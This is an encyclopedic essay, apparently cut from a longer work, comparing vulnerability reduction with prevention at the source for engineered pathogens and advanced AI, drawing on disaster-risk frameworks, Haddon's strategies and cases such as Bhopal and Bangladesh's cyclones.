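# Reducing vulnerability or preventing human-made hazards at their source

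## How disaster risk reduction divides a threat into hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster risk reduction is the policy field that tries to prevent new disaster risk, reduce existing risk and manage what remains. Governments coordinate it through the Sendai Framework, a UN agreement for 2015–2030 that covers man-made as well as natural hazards. The field developed around earthquakes, floods and storms, and its practitioners start from the observation that whether an earthquake becomes a disaster depends on what it strikes. Strong shaking under an empty desert harms nobody, but the same shaking under a city of unreinforced brick buildings can kill thousands.

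Researchers now apply the same framework to engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria that people have built or deliberately altered) and advanced artificial intelligence. People produce these threats, so governments could in principle regulate or stop the producers. The worst outcomes might also leave nobody able to rebuild. It is therefore unclear whether efforts should focus on making societies less vulnerable, as in earthquake planning, or on the people who create the threats.

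### The three terms

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) gives the standard definitions, which the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed on 2 February 2017. A **hazard** is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. **Exposure** is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in places that a hazard can reach. **Vulnerability** covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

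When a river floods, the flood is the hazard and the houses on the flood plain are the exposure. Vulnerability includes the houses' mud walls and the poverty of a family that cannot afford to rebuild.

The definition of hazard includes human activity. The working group sorted hazards by origin into natural ones, anthropogenic ones (those that human activities and choices induce entirely or predominantly) and socionatural ones, which combine the two. It listed pathogens as biological hazards, and factory explosions and dam failures as technological ones. It left out armed conflict, which falls under other bodies of law. A virus that leaks from a laboratory is therefore clearly a hazard in the UN's sense, but it is less clear whether a virus that an army releases in wartime is one.

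AI fits this division less neatly. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), used a survey of experts to identify ten of the 302 hazards in the UN's catalogue that could escalate into a worldwide catastrophe. The catalogue does not seem to include AI-related hazards, so the briefing treats AI, like climate change, as a "transformative process" that can create or amplify other hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities. That seems right, since an AI system might help somebody design a pathogen, which affects the hazard, and might also leave a hospital unable to work when its software fails, which is vulnerability. But it means that "the hazard" in a discussion of AI can be several different things, so a writer has to say which.

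### Risk as a product

PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on the UN's information site for the field, prints the relation between the terms as a multiplication:

**Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability**

Because hazard, exposure and vulnerability are multiplied rather than added, risk is zero if any one of them is zero, and halving any one of them halves the risk.

People use this formula more often as a conceptual framework than to calculate risk. The working group called disaster risk "a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity" rather than a product of them. Capacity means the strengths and resources a society has for managing risk. The group added that losses are "often difficult to quantify", though planners can map risk "in broad terms at least". Insurers put numbers into models of this kind for earthquakes and floods because the records of past events are long, but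 no such record exists for engineered pandemics.

Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability makes it easy to assume that one can change without affecting the others. This is true of earthquakes, since a fault slips at the same rate whatever the local building code. It is less true of attacks. An attacker may pick the weakest target or give up on a strong one, so vulnerability partly determines how often the hazard occurs.

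Earthquakes set the pattern for the field because the hazard is mostly beyond human control. People trigger some earthquakes by injecting fluid underground or filling reservoirs, but nobody can lower the rate at which the great natural faults slip. Planners can change exposure, meaning who lives near the faults, and vulnerability, meaning how well the buildings stand up to shaking.

In a hypothetical example, a town of 10,000 people sits on a fault where a strong earthquake comes on average once in a hundred years and kills 5% of those present. A second town of the same size has no fault, but a factory there stores a tank of poisonous gas that has the same odds of bursting and would kill the same share of people.

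| Case | Hazard (events per year) | Exposure (people) | Vulnerability (share killed) | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, no measures | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2,000 people move away | 0.01 | 8,000 | 0.05 | 4 |
| The town also strengthens its buildings | 0.01 | 8,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Gas tank, no measures | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 |
| The factory fits a better tank | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
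| The factory switches to a harmless chemical | 0 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the earthquake town, the hazard in the first column stays the same. Residents can lower the figure in the last column, but to reach zero they would have to abandon the town or have buildings that no earthquake can bring down. The factory town reaches zero without moving any households.

A tenfold cut in hazard, exposure or vulnerability reduces expected deaths equally, so whether it is better to act on the hazard depends on what each cut costs and whether it lasts. Suppose the factory gives up the gas and a year later a rival firm builds an identical tank across the river. Expected deaths would return to five a year. If the town had instead spent the money on sealed shelters and gas alarms that brought the share killed down to 1%, the new tank would kill one person a year on average, whoever owned it. Much of the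 disagreement about pathogens and AI is over how likely others are to create a hazard that one party has given up.

The averages also don't show when the deaths occur. "Five deaths a year" in this example means 500 deaths on one day each century and none in between. A town can survive that because neighbours send help and people rebuild. If the exposed population is all of humanity, there is nobody outside the disaster to send help.

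### Catastrophes of the largest kind

Stauffer and colleagues describe global catastrophic risks as events that could kill at least 10% of the world's population, or alter the course of humanity, but from which recovery is possible. Existential risks are events that could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

They concede that the 10% threshold is arbitrary, and that some researchers would set it at 25% and add severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They put the death toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, around 0.1% of the world's population, so a global catastrophe by their definition would be at least a hundred times larger. Critics object that the definition sets no time frame.

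A global catastrophe differs from an existential one in whether people can recover, which the death toll alone does not determine. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, while one that killed fewer people but permanently wrecked civilisation would be existential.

### Haddon's ten strategies

Road safety offers a finer tool than these three terms for comparing particular measures. William Haddon, an American physician who led the federal highway safety agency and then the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued in papers of 1970 and 1973 that injuries, like infections, have a physical cause. Energy damages the body when it arrives in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. Haddon listed ten strategies for interrupting that energy on its way from its source to the victim.

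Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, summarised Haddon's strategies with examples such as not making gunpowder, putting a safety catch on a gun, stringing electric lines out of reach, treating the brittle bones that make a fall dangerous, and getting the injured to a surgeon quickly. For polio, their equivalents were keeping children away from swimming pools during epidemics, vaccinating them, and rehabilitating those the virus had paralysed. There is therefore a precedent for applying the scheme to a virus, but applying it to an AI system is a looser use. The table below restates Haddon's strategies in plainer words, with illustrative examples.

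| Strategy | Earthquake | Engineered virus | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | None | Do not build the virus; refuse orders for its DNA | Do not train a system with the dangerous capability |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | None | Work with a weakened strain | Train a less capable system |
| 3. Prevent its release | None | Use high-containment laboratories | Guard the model's files against theft |
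| 4. Slow or limit the release | None | Isolate the first people to fall ill | Open access in stages, to vetted users first |
| 5. Separate it from people in space or time | Keep housing off the fault | Close schools and offices | Keep the system off the networks that run power grids |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Mount the building on shock-absorbing bearings | Wear masks, filter indoor air | Filter what the system may send out |
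| 7. Modify the surface it strikes | Bolt down shelves, hang lighter ceilings | Disinfect shared surfaces | Require human approval before a payment goes through |
| 8. Strengthen what it could harm | Reinforce walls | Vaccinate | Repair flaws in other software |
| 9. Detect damage early and limit it | Send rescue teams, cut off the gas | Test, trace contacts and treat | Report incidents, shut down affected machines |
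| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Rebuild | Care for the disabled, reopen services | Restore data from offline backups |

The top cell of the earthquake column is empty because the hazard is fixed, as in the risk equation. The other two columns have an entry in every row, but an entry means only that someone could try the measure, and some measures are much harder to carry out than others.

The analogy with energy also fits less well in the middle of the list. The energy of a crash dissipates within a second, but a virus multiplies in the people it infects, and anyone who has the files of an AI model can copy them. The amount of hazard may therefore grow after release, in which case barriers and distance have to keep working against a growing hazard. The measures in the bottom rows still matter when those in the top rows fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities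 (2026)* calls incident response and resilience necessary, "particularly when prevention is difficult", but concedes that it is hard to prepare for unknown future incidents.

Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, value the first strategy on the list because it makes people ask whether a hazard they take for granted has to exist. Nobody has to make cigarettes or toys with lead paint, for example. But Baker and Haddon argued that the best remedy does not always address the cause. Drunk or suicidal drivers start many crashes, but screening drivers is not necessarily the best way to save lives, since guardrails and airbags protect people whoever started the crash. They wanted to give priority to whatever reduces losses most. By that reasoning, because people make pathogens and AI systems, policy can use the strategies at the top of the list, but this does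 not show that it should concentrate on them.

They also favoured measures, anywhere on the list, that work without the cooperation of the people at risk, such as purifying the public water supply, over measures that need it, such as telling every household to boil its own. This preference favours not creating a hazard, which requires no cooperation from potential victims, but it favours airbags for the same reason.

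### Where the source is

Which step counts as the source of a hazard depends on where one starts the chain of events. For example, a person might use an AI model to design the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, order the DNA from a commercial supplier, grow a live virus from it and release it, making people ill. Many suppliers screen orders by checking the sequence, and sometimes the customer, before they make anything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical thing.

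If the hazard is a pathogen, screening DNA orders acts at the source, because refusing an order stops the virus from being made. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, lists DNA screening among measures for building societal resilience against AI-enabled biological attacks, in the same table as contact tracing and vaccine stockpiles.

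Both classifications are defensible. Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, and if the AI model is the hazard, a DNA supplier is downstream of it, among the parts of society that have to cope with what the model makes possible. Their definitions also allow this classification. They divide resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting, where resisting means reducing the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. The UN working group's definition of resilience also includes "resist", but there it means resisting the *effects* of a hazard, which is narrower.

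Prevention at the source means stopping, limiting or changing the activity that produces a hazard, so that the hazard does not arise or is smaller. Whether a measure works at the source therefore depends on which hazard is meant. DNA screening does if the hazard is the engineered virus, but not if it is the AI model. For the model, prevention at the source would mean limiting its training or release.

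The word "mitigation" causes worse confusion because it means different things in disaster and climate policy. In disaster policy it means lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, such as by building earthquake-resistant structures. In climate policy, as the UN's working group warned, it means reducing the greenhouse gas emissions that cause climate change. The climate sense is prevention at the source, while the disaster sense mostly concerns later effects. A climate negotiator and a disaster planner could therefore both agree to prioritize mitigation but mean nearly opposite things. "Prevention" is also ambiguous, since the working group's examples of it include vaccination and seismic design, which leave the hazard unchanged.

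### Four views and three disputes

Writers fall roughly into four groups on how far the vulnerability approach fits engineered pathogens and advanced AI. One group would start by reducing vulnerability, as with earthquakes. A second would put prevention at the source first, because these hazards depend on human choices. A third would combine prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence, and restrict the hazard mainly to gain time to build the other layers. The fourth doubts that these approaches differ much, arguing that disaster risk reduction, properly understood, already includes prevention at the source.

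They disagree about whether anyone can stop these hazards at the source, whether societies can reduce their vulnerability enough to matter, and how the possibility of no recovery affects both strategies.

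## The case for reducing vulnerability first

The idea that policy should start with vulnerability comes from researchers who worked on droughts, floods and earthquakes in poor countries during the 1970s. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner set out an early version of it in 1976 in *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*, a short article in *Nature*. They observed that disasters had become more frequent over the previous half-century, although nothing suggested that natural hazards had worsened. They concluded that more people had become vulnerable to ordinary extremes of nature.

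In *At Risk* (2003; first edition 1994), Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues define vulnerability as the characteristics of a person or group, and of their situation, that influence their capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a natural hazard. This is narrower than the UN's definition because it covers only people. They call buildings unsafe and economies fragile instead. An analyst using their definition must therefore ask why a particular family lives in an unsafe building.

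In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the same book, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues define risk as hazard times vulnerability (R = H × V). They include exposure in vulnerability by counting how many vulnerable people are in the hazard's way when it strikes. They ask planners to give the social causes of vulnerability at least as much weight as hazards, but they focus mostly on the social causes. Their reason is close to the one given in 1976: most researchers agreed that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more common in recent decades, so social change had to explain the rise in disasters. They concede that better reporting accounts for some of the rise, but the trend seemed too steep for that alone. Climate change has since weakened the premise for heatwaves and heavy rain, though not for earthquakes.

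### From root causes to unsafe conditions

The book's central model, "pressure and release", shows people caught between a hazard on one side and a chain of social causes on the other. The chain starts with root causes, the ideologies and the political and economic systems that determine who gets power and resources. Dynamic pressures are the processes through which root causes take effect in a particular place and time. Wisner and colleagues single out seven: population change, urbanisation, war, global economic pressures such as foreign debt, the degradation of natural resources, global environmental change and harmful trends in farming. The chain ends in unsafe conditions, such as a flimsy house on a steep slope.

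The chain of causes behind Mexico City's vulnerability to earthquakes goes back to 1521, when the Spanish, having conquered the Aztecs, chose to build on the bed of a lake they had drained. Wisner and colleagues count that decision as a root cause and recent urban growth as a dynamic pressure. The unsafe condition is a tall building on soft sediment, which amplifies shaking. In 1985 an earthquake centred more than 300 kilometres away, near the Pacific coast, killed thousands of people in the city. Afterwards many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts. Wisner and colleagues explain that a home near the centre provides income as well as shelter for people who live by casual work or street trading, and that fares from a distant suburb could take up much of a poor household's budget. Condemning unsafe buildings and offering flats on the outskirts would therefore not have met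 these residents' needs.

The "release" half of the model runs the chain in reverse, so that changes such as land reform or better public health leave fewer people in unsafe conditions. Enforcing a building code acts near the end of the chain and works sooner, but Wisner and colleagues expect vulnerability to return if the root causes remain. The 1976 earthquake in Guatemala killed slum dwellers and poor Mayan villagers at the highest rates, while middle-class families lived in stronger houses on safer ground and recovered more easily. In the civil war that continued until 1996, the army herded hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements and others fled, often to marginal and dangerous places. Each such disaster leaves its victims with fewer savings, which makes the next flood or drought worse for them.

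The best argument for reducing vulnerability first is that it protects people against many hazards at once. A poor household on a ravine is vulnerable to landslides, earthquakes, cholera and a rise in food prices. A secure income and a sound house protect it against all of these, while a measure aimed at one hazard does nothing about the others. PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* gives the slogan that has come out of this work: "While many hazards cannot be prevented, disasters can be."

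Some critics of the model complained that its talk of root causes amounts to a call for social revolution and gives planners nothing they can act on immediately. Others complained that the book does not trace causes as far as the global inequalities that make people poor. Faas (2016) records further complaints that vulnerability is hard to measure and that the concept portrays people as lacking agency. Wisner and colleagues accept part of the complaint about agency and now write about people's capacities as well. The measurement problem is more serious for anyone who wants to spend money on reducing vulnerability, because they need to know whether it has fallen.

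### Evidence from storms and earthquakes

Bangladesh is the best-known success in reducing vulnerability. In November 1970 a cyclone drove the sea over the low coast and islands of what was then East Pakistan and killed at least 300,000 people. Another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of comparable strength, killed between 3,000 and 4,500 in 2007, although the population had roughly doubled since 1970. Over those decades the government and the Red Crescent had trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village, and builders had put up raised concrete shelters along the coast.

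Luck accounts for some of the difference. Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a thinly populated mangrove forest, and largely missed high tide, so fewer people faced a deep surge than in 1970. Still, deaths fell about a hundredfold, and Bangladesh saved most of the people its cyclones would once have killed while it was still a poor country.

In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off central Chile released about 500 times as much energy. Haiti's government counted more than 200,000 dead, while a little over 500 people died in Chile. Other estimates for Haiti are much lower, but even 100,000 would be nearly 200 times the Chilean toll. Chile had tightened and enforced its building codes after earlier earthquakes, whereas most buildings in Port-au-Prince were concrete and block with little or no reinforcing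 steel.

However, the energy released at a fault is a poor guide to the shaking in a city. The Haitian fault broke at shallow depth about 25 kilometres from the capital, while the Chilean rupture lay mostly under the sea. The shaking on land was therefore much closer to equal than the magnitudes suggest, which makes the comparison less dramatic but fairer. Building quality probably explains most of the remaining gap.

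These cases come from a handful of countries that researchers often cite. The International Red Cross made a broader comparison of 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000, grouping countries by the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, health and education. Wisner and colleagues give the averages.

| Level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster (US$ millions) |
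|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | 79 |
| Medium | 145 | 209 |
| High | 23 | 636 |

A disaster in the least developed countries killed about 46 times as many people as one in the most developed. Financial losses are higher in rich countries because they have more property to lose. The figures do not control for the type of hazard, so some of the gap in deaths reflects where different hazards strike, such as drought in the Sahel and windstorms in Germany.

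In *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, Formetta and Feyen (2019) combined maps of population and economic output with a database of disaster losses for 1980 to 2016. For each period they divided deaths by the number of people exposed, and economic losses by the economic output exposed, so that population growth on a flood plain would not by itself look like rising vulnerability. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5.

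Formetta and Feyen also found that vulnerability falls as wealth rises, most steeply at the lowest incomes, and that poorer countries had been catching up. Across the seven hazards in the study, however, the death rate was still 4.4 times higher in low-income than in high-income countries (Climate Change Post, 2019). The underlying databases cover only direct, immediately visible losses (Climate Change Post, 2019), so they leave out a farmer who survives a flood but loses his livelihood over the following year.

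This method measures vulnerability as deaths per person exposed, so vulnerability would appear to fall if storms in the later decade happened to be milder, even if nobody had built a shelter. A few enormous events also dominate the totals, so ten-year averages can vary widely. The geophysicist B. B. Cael analyzed nearly 2,000 of the deadliest climate-related events since 1988 with a statistical method meant to allow for this variability, and found a mix of progress and growing risk, according to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*. The death counts are uncertain too. Wisner and colleagues cite tolls for the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California ranging from 33 to more than 150, depending on who defines an earthquake death.

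None of this overturns the finding that societies have cut deaths from many natural hazards severalfold without reducing the hazards themselves. The World Meteorological Organization, using different data, found that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* attributes falling disaster deaths largely to billions of people gaining solid houses, electricity, clean water and enough money to absorb a shock. That fits the claim that general protection works against many hazards, but it credits economic growth, which Wisner and colleagues view with much more suspicion.

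### Carrying the argument to human extinction

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who approach the subject from law and policy, brought this tradition into the study of existential risk. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), they object that writers on human extinction mostly list hazards, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a superintelligent machine. They apply the disaster planner's formula instead, describing a hazard as "what kills us" and a vulnerability as "how we die".

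Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about, and match all but the ontological kind to a legal idea.

| Kind | Origin | Legal counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human and living on Earth | None | People need a constant supply of food, which a volcanic winter would cut off |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | Omission | No country has an asteroid defence in place |
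| Active | People have built something carelessly | Negligence | Farmers worldwide plant the same few crop varieties, which one engineered disease could destroy |
| Intentional | Somebody keeps the weakness for a purpose | Intention | Intelligence services keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them |

The kinds of vulnerability are ordered by how much law can do about them. Law can do almost nothing about the human need for food, but it can do something about a spy agency that leaves a hole in the software of a power station. The passive and active kinds each include weaknesses in what people build, in institutions and in culture. For example, a deep distrust of government that leads people to ignore emergency instructions is a cultural weakness.

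Their central claim is that an extreme hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. Historians of collapsed civilisations describe slow decline, or a modest shock to an already fragile society. Preventing one extreme hazard may therefore do little to reduce the total risk. Defeating a global pandemic would be a hollow victory, they write, if humanity succumbed to social strife or ecological collapse decades later. They add that a neat technical fix can make matters worse, because politicians may adopt it as a symbolic measure and skip harder reforms.

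The argument that other paths remain open is strongest when the danger is spread over many of them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are five independent paths to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance this century. The combined risk is about 9.6%, and closing one path completely lowers it to 7.8%. If all five do their damage through the same weaknesses, and repairing those weaknesses cuts each path's probability by a third, the combined risk falls to 6.5%. If one path instead has an 8% chance and the other four have 0.5% each, the combined risk is about the same, at 9.8%. Closing the large path then lowers it to 2%, while the general repair lowers it only to 6.6%. Somebody who thinks that most of the danger comes from engineered pathogens or AI can therefore accept everything Liu and colleagues write about the other paths and still put most of the effort into those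 two.

Preventing hazards at their source can also create new risks. Liu and colleagues imagine AI surveillance that catches a lone fanatic building a virus. The same system could help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which would destabilize deterrence. They concede that reducing vulnerability can backfire in the same way.

Liu and colleagues stretch the word "vulnerability" when they list misaligned AI and groups that wish to end the world as intentional vulnerabilities. Under the UN's definitions, an AI system that attacks people or a sect that releases a virus is a hazard. Calling it a vulnerability makes "reduce vulnerability" include prevention at the source. Liu and colleagues also accept that for a small subset of hazards of enormous magnitude, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable,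 vulnerability and exposure hardly matter and the only option is to manage the hazard directly. They call work on superintelligence crucial but incomplete. The case for reducing vulnerability first therefore depends heavily on whether an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI would belong to that subset, and their framework's only test for this is the size of the hazard.

### The argument from ignorance

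Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, reached a similar priority by reasoning from uncertainty. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. Anticipation requires people to know in advance which dangers are real, but most of the dangers experts can imagine never occur, and some occur that nobody foresaw. Money spent on preventing the wrong danger is wasted, whereas people can use wealth, knowledge and spare capacity against whichever dangers do occur.

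Suppose one of ten equally likely dangers will strike, and a government can afford to prevent any two of them completely. Its choice has a 20% chance of including the right one, so it cuts expected harm by 20%. Spending the same money on hospitals, food reserves and skilled engineers would do twice as much good if it reduced the harm from any danger by 40%. But if forecasters could narrow the list to two, the government could prevent both and avoid the harm entirely. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense where a danger is predictable and people know what to do about it.

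His second argument was that people find out what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting mistakes, so a rule against trying anything until it is proven safe also blocks discoveries that would have made people safer. He compared this to jogging, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. A regulator who considered only the risk during the run would ban jogging.

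Wildavsky thought that economic growth and free markets made societies resilient, while Wisner and colleagues blame debt programmes and cuts in public spending for making the poor more vulnerable. Both would want a society to be able to absorb shocks, but they would disagree about nearly every law that might achieve this.

The evidence from Bangladesh also fits Wildavsky's scheme less well than it first appears. People on that coast know cyclones will come and roughly how high the water can rise. A raised shelter protects against a particular, predicted danger, so in his terms it is a form of anticipation, even though it does nothing to reduce the hazard itself. The same is true of Chilean building codes. Success against hazards with a long record is weak evidence that general preparedness would work against a hazard nobody has seen.

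Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and public bodies have to reorganise before they can make much use of a new technology. That would leave time to adapt. They recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks from AI and oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful systems in few hands through measures such as licensing developers or restricting the release of model files.

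One objection to restricting AI is that limits would become harder to enforce. Knowledge of how to build AI models circulates widely and the cost of reaching any given capability falls, so a limit that binds a few large companies today would have to bind far more people later. Another is that restriction creates its own vulnerability. If a whole economy depends on a handful of providers, a flaw in one model or misconduct by one company affects everybody at once. Fewer independent researchers could look for flaws, and defenders would have less access to tools that attackers might obtain anyway.

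Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably prevent its own misuse. Someone planning to defraud a company's employees by email can ask a model for a persuasive message that looks like ordinary marketing. The model has no information about what the sender will do with it. The email provider, the browser and the employer's security staff have more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there. Those defences work whether a person, an open model or a stolen one wrote the message.

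They argue that most such measures are worth taking even if their own forecast is wrong. Secure software is worth having either way, but that does not settle how much to rely on it. Their case for resilience over restriction depends on slow adoption, which gives institutions a series of moderate failures to learn from. If an AI system could do irreversible damage early on, or if capabilities spread much faster than institutions change, institutions would have too few chances to learn from failure. Wildavsky's approach has the same limit, since it assumes people will survive their mistakes and be able to correct them.

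### Hazards that grow, spread and adapt

Opponents of this view point out that nearly all of its evidence comes from hazards that do not respond to defences. A cyclone weakens over land whether or not there are shelters on the coast, but a virus multiplies in every person it infects. Chilean engineers could design for a known range of shaking because earthquakes do not adapt to building codes, whereas someone engineering a pathogen can find out which vaccines a country holds.

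The record on storms and earthquakes overstates how much reducing vulnerability helps against attacks, mainly because attackers adapt. Suppose a country has ten weak points, a strike on any one of them would kill 1,000 people, and the country repairs nine. A natural hazard that strikes one of the ten at random now kills 100 people on average, down from 1,000. An attacker who knows which one is unrepaired will strike there and still kill 1,000. The expected loss from a natural hazard is an average over the weak points, while the expected loss from a well-informed attacker is the maximum. Real attackers know less than this and make mistakes, so repairs still help.

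Wisner and colleagues left out technological hazards because they wanted to show the human causes behind disasters that people blame on nature, and saw "little point in looking at specifically human-created hazards". They left out nuclear war because people produce it directly. They thought the worst epidemics, such as the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919, might show the limits of the vulnerability approach, since these killed with apparently little distinction between social groups. These exclusions cover many deaths. In their own rough tally of 434 million deaths from disasters, violence and accidents between 1900 and 1999, political violence accounts for 62%, while rapid-onset natural disasters, such as earthquakes, floods and storms, account for about 2%.

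Defenders of the approach reply that human-made hazards also do their damage through existing weaknesses. When toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant at Bhopal in India in 1984, it killed thousands of people, many of them in the squatter settlements around the site. Wisner and colleagues treat Bhopal as a marginal case for their subject, but they trace the settlements to the same forces that push poor families onto unstable hillsides in other cities. Land prices had led poorer people to live near the plant, where they were more exposed to the gas.

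Vulnerability still matters when a hazard can spread. HIV passes from person to person and evolves quickly, yet of the 34 million people living with the virus at the end of 1999, 25 million were in sub-Saharan Africa. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from software. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors used in computers all over the world. Even with the help of AI, an attacker could not exploit such flaws if they did not exist.

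This reply correctly establishes that vulnerability affects how much harm a human-made hazard does, but hardly anyone disputes that. Defenders of starting with vulnerability would also have to show that reducing it is cheaper or more reliable than acting on the hazard. That is doubtful for Bhopal, where moving tens of thousands of squatters and keeping others from taking their place would have meant confronting the city's whole land market, while a single company controlled the gas.

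Even some natural hazards can be reduced at their source. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and suffocated 1,700 people in their sleep. Wisner and colleagues cite it as a rare disaster in which social differences hardly mattered. Engineers have since put pipes into the lake to let the gas out gradually.

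## The case for preventing the hazard at its source

Most natural hazards can't be reduced at their source, though Lake Nyos is an exception. People who make a hazard, however, can in principle make less of it or none. Those who favor putting prevention at the source first argue from this difference and three other premises.

### Four premises

**How often a human-made hazard occurs depends on human decisions.** The factory with the gas tank could switch to a safer chemical. But that decision belongs to whoever creates the hazard, and a government that wants to prevent it may have no authority over them, as with a laboratory abroad.

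**Human-made hazards often have few producers.** The gas at Bhopal came from one plant, and inspecting one plant is cheaper than sealing every house in a city. But the number of producers may grow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect with AI.

**The harm may spread faster than people can build a defence.** Suppose 100 people carry a new virus and infections double every three days. Unchecked, the virus would infect about 100 million people in 60 days. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and more become immune, so this calculation overstates the spread. Vaccine developers worked faster in 2020 than ever before, but the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine still reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A defence against a fast hazard therefore has to exist beforehand.

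**Those who create a risk should bear its cost.** In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed the principle that polluters should pay for pollution. Reducing vulnerability tends to shift the cost to others, by asking people who live near a plant to move or taxpayers to buy masks. Damages paid afterwards are a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is very large. Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, settled in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people whose claims succeeded. A company that started a pandemic could pay only a tiny part of the loss, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough.

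Because a government could tax the producers and spend the money on vaccines, fairness favours prevention only if defences are also too slow or too expensive and somebody can control the producers.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Chemical engineers made a version of this argument before anyone applied it to pathogens or AI. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, Kletz suggested eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. A 1974 explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, had prompted his thinking. A temporary pipe failed and a cloud of hot cyclohexane caught fire, killing 28 people. Only a few per cent of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the plant, so the operators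 had to keep a large amount of it circulating. With a more efficient reaction, the plant would have held much less cyclohexane that could burn.

Engineers call this approach inherent safety. AIChE, the professional body for American chemical engineers, names four ways to achieve it: substitution (using a safer material), simplification (leaving less to go wrong), moderation (running the process under milder conditions) and minimization (keeping less of the dangerous material on site). The oldest example AIChE gives is a village built on high ground instead of behind dikes. In the UN's terms, building on high ground reduces exposure to the flood but doesn't change the flood itself, so inherent safety is slightly broader than prevention at the source.

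Bhopal became the standard case for preventing a hazard at its source. To make the insecticide carbaryl, the plant first produced methyl isocyanate, an intermediate that was used up in the next step. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, by a route that is still in dispute. The mixture heated up, and poisonous vapour escaped over the city. Managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cold, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas could not have coped with so much of it.

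The lesson Kletz drew was not about maintaining safety equipment but that storing the intermediate, methyl isocyanate, was convenient and not essential. The plant could have used it as fast as it made it. It could also have combined the same raw materials in a different order, which yields carbaryl without producing any methyl isocyanate. Both routes need phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War, so changing the order would have eliminated only one of the two poisons.

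Companies responded at very different speeds. DuPont, which had stored large amounts of methyl isocyanate in Texas to make its own insecticides, developed a process that produced the chemical on site and used it at once, so that only kilograms were present at any time. At Institute, West Virginia, Union Carbide and the later owners of its plant continued to store it in bulk. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers close to a tank holding several tonnes of it. Bayer, by then the owner, cut its stocks by 80% and stopped using the chemical in 2011, 27 years after Bhopal. Reducing the methyl isocyanate at the Texas site did not remove its other hazards, and in 2014 a leak of methyl mercaptan, another toxic ingredient of the insecticides made there, killed four workers.

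This history supports the engineering claim, since a plant with only a few kilograms of methyl isocyanate cannot repeat the Bhopal disaster. It gives less reason to expect producers to act readily, because the owners of one site kept a known danger for decades to make a cheap insecticide.

### Bostrom on priorities and on dangerous inventions

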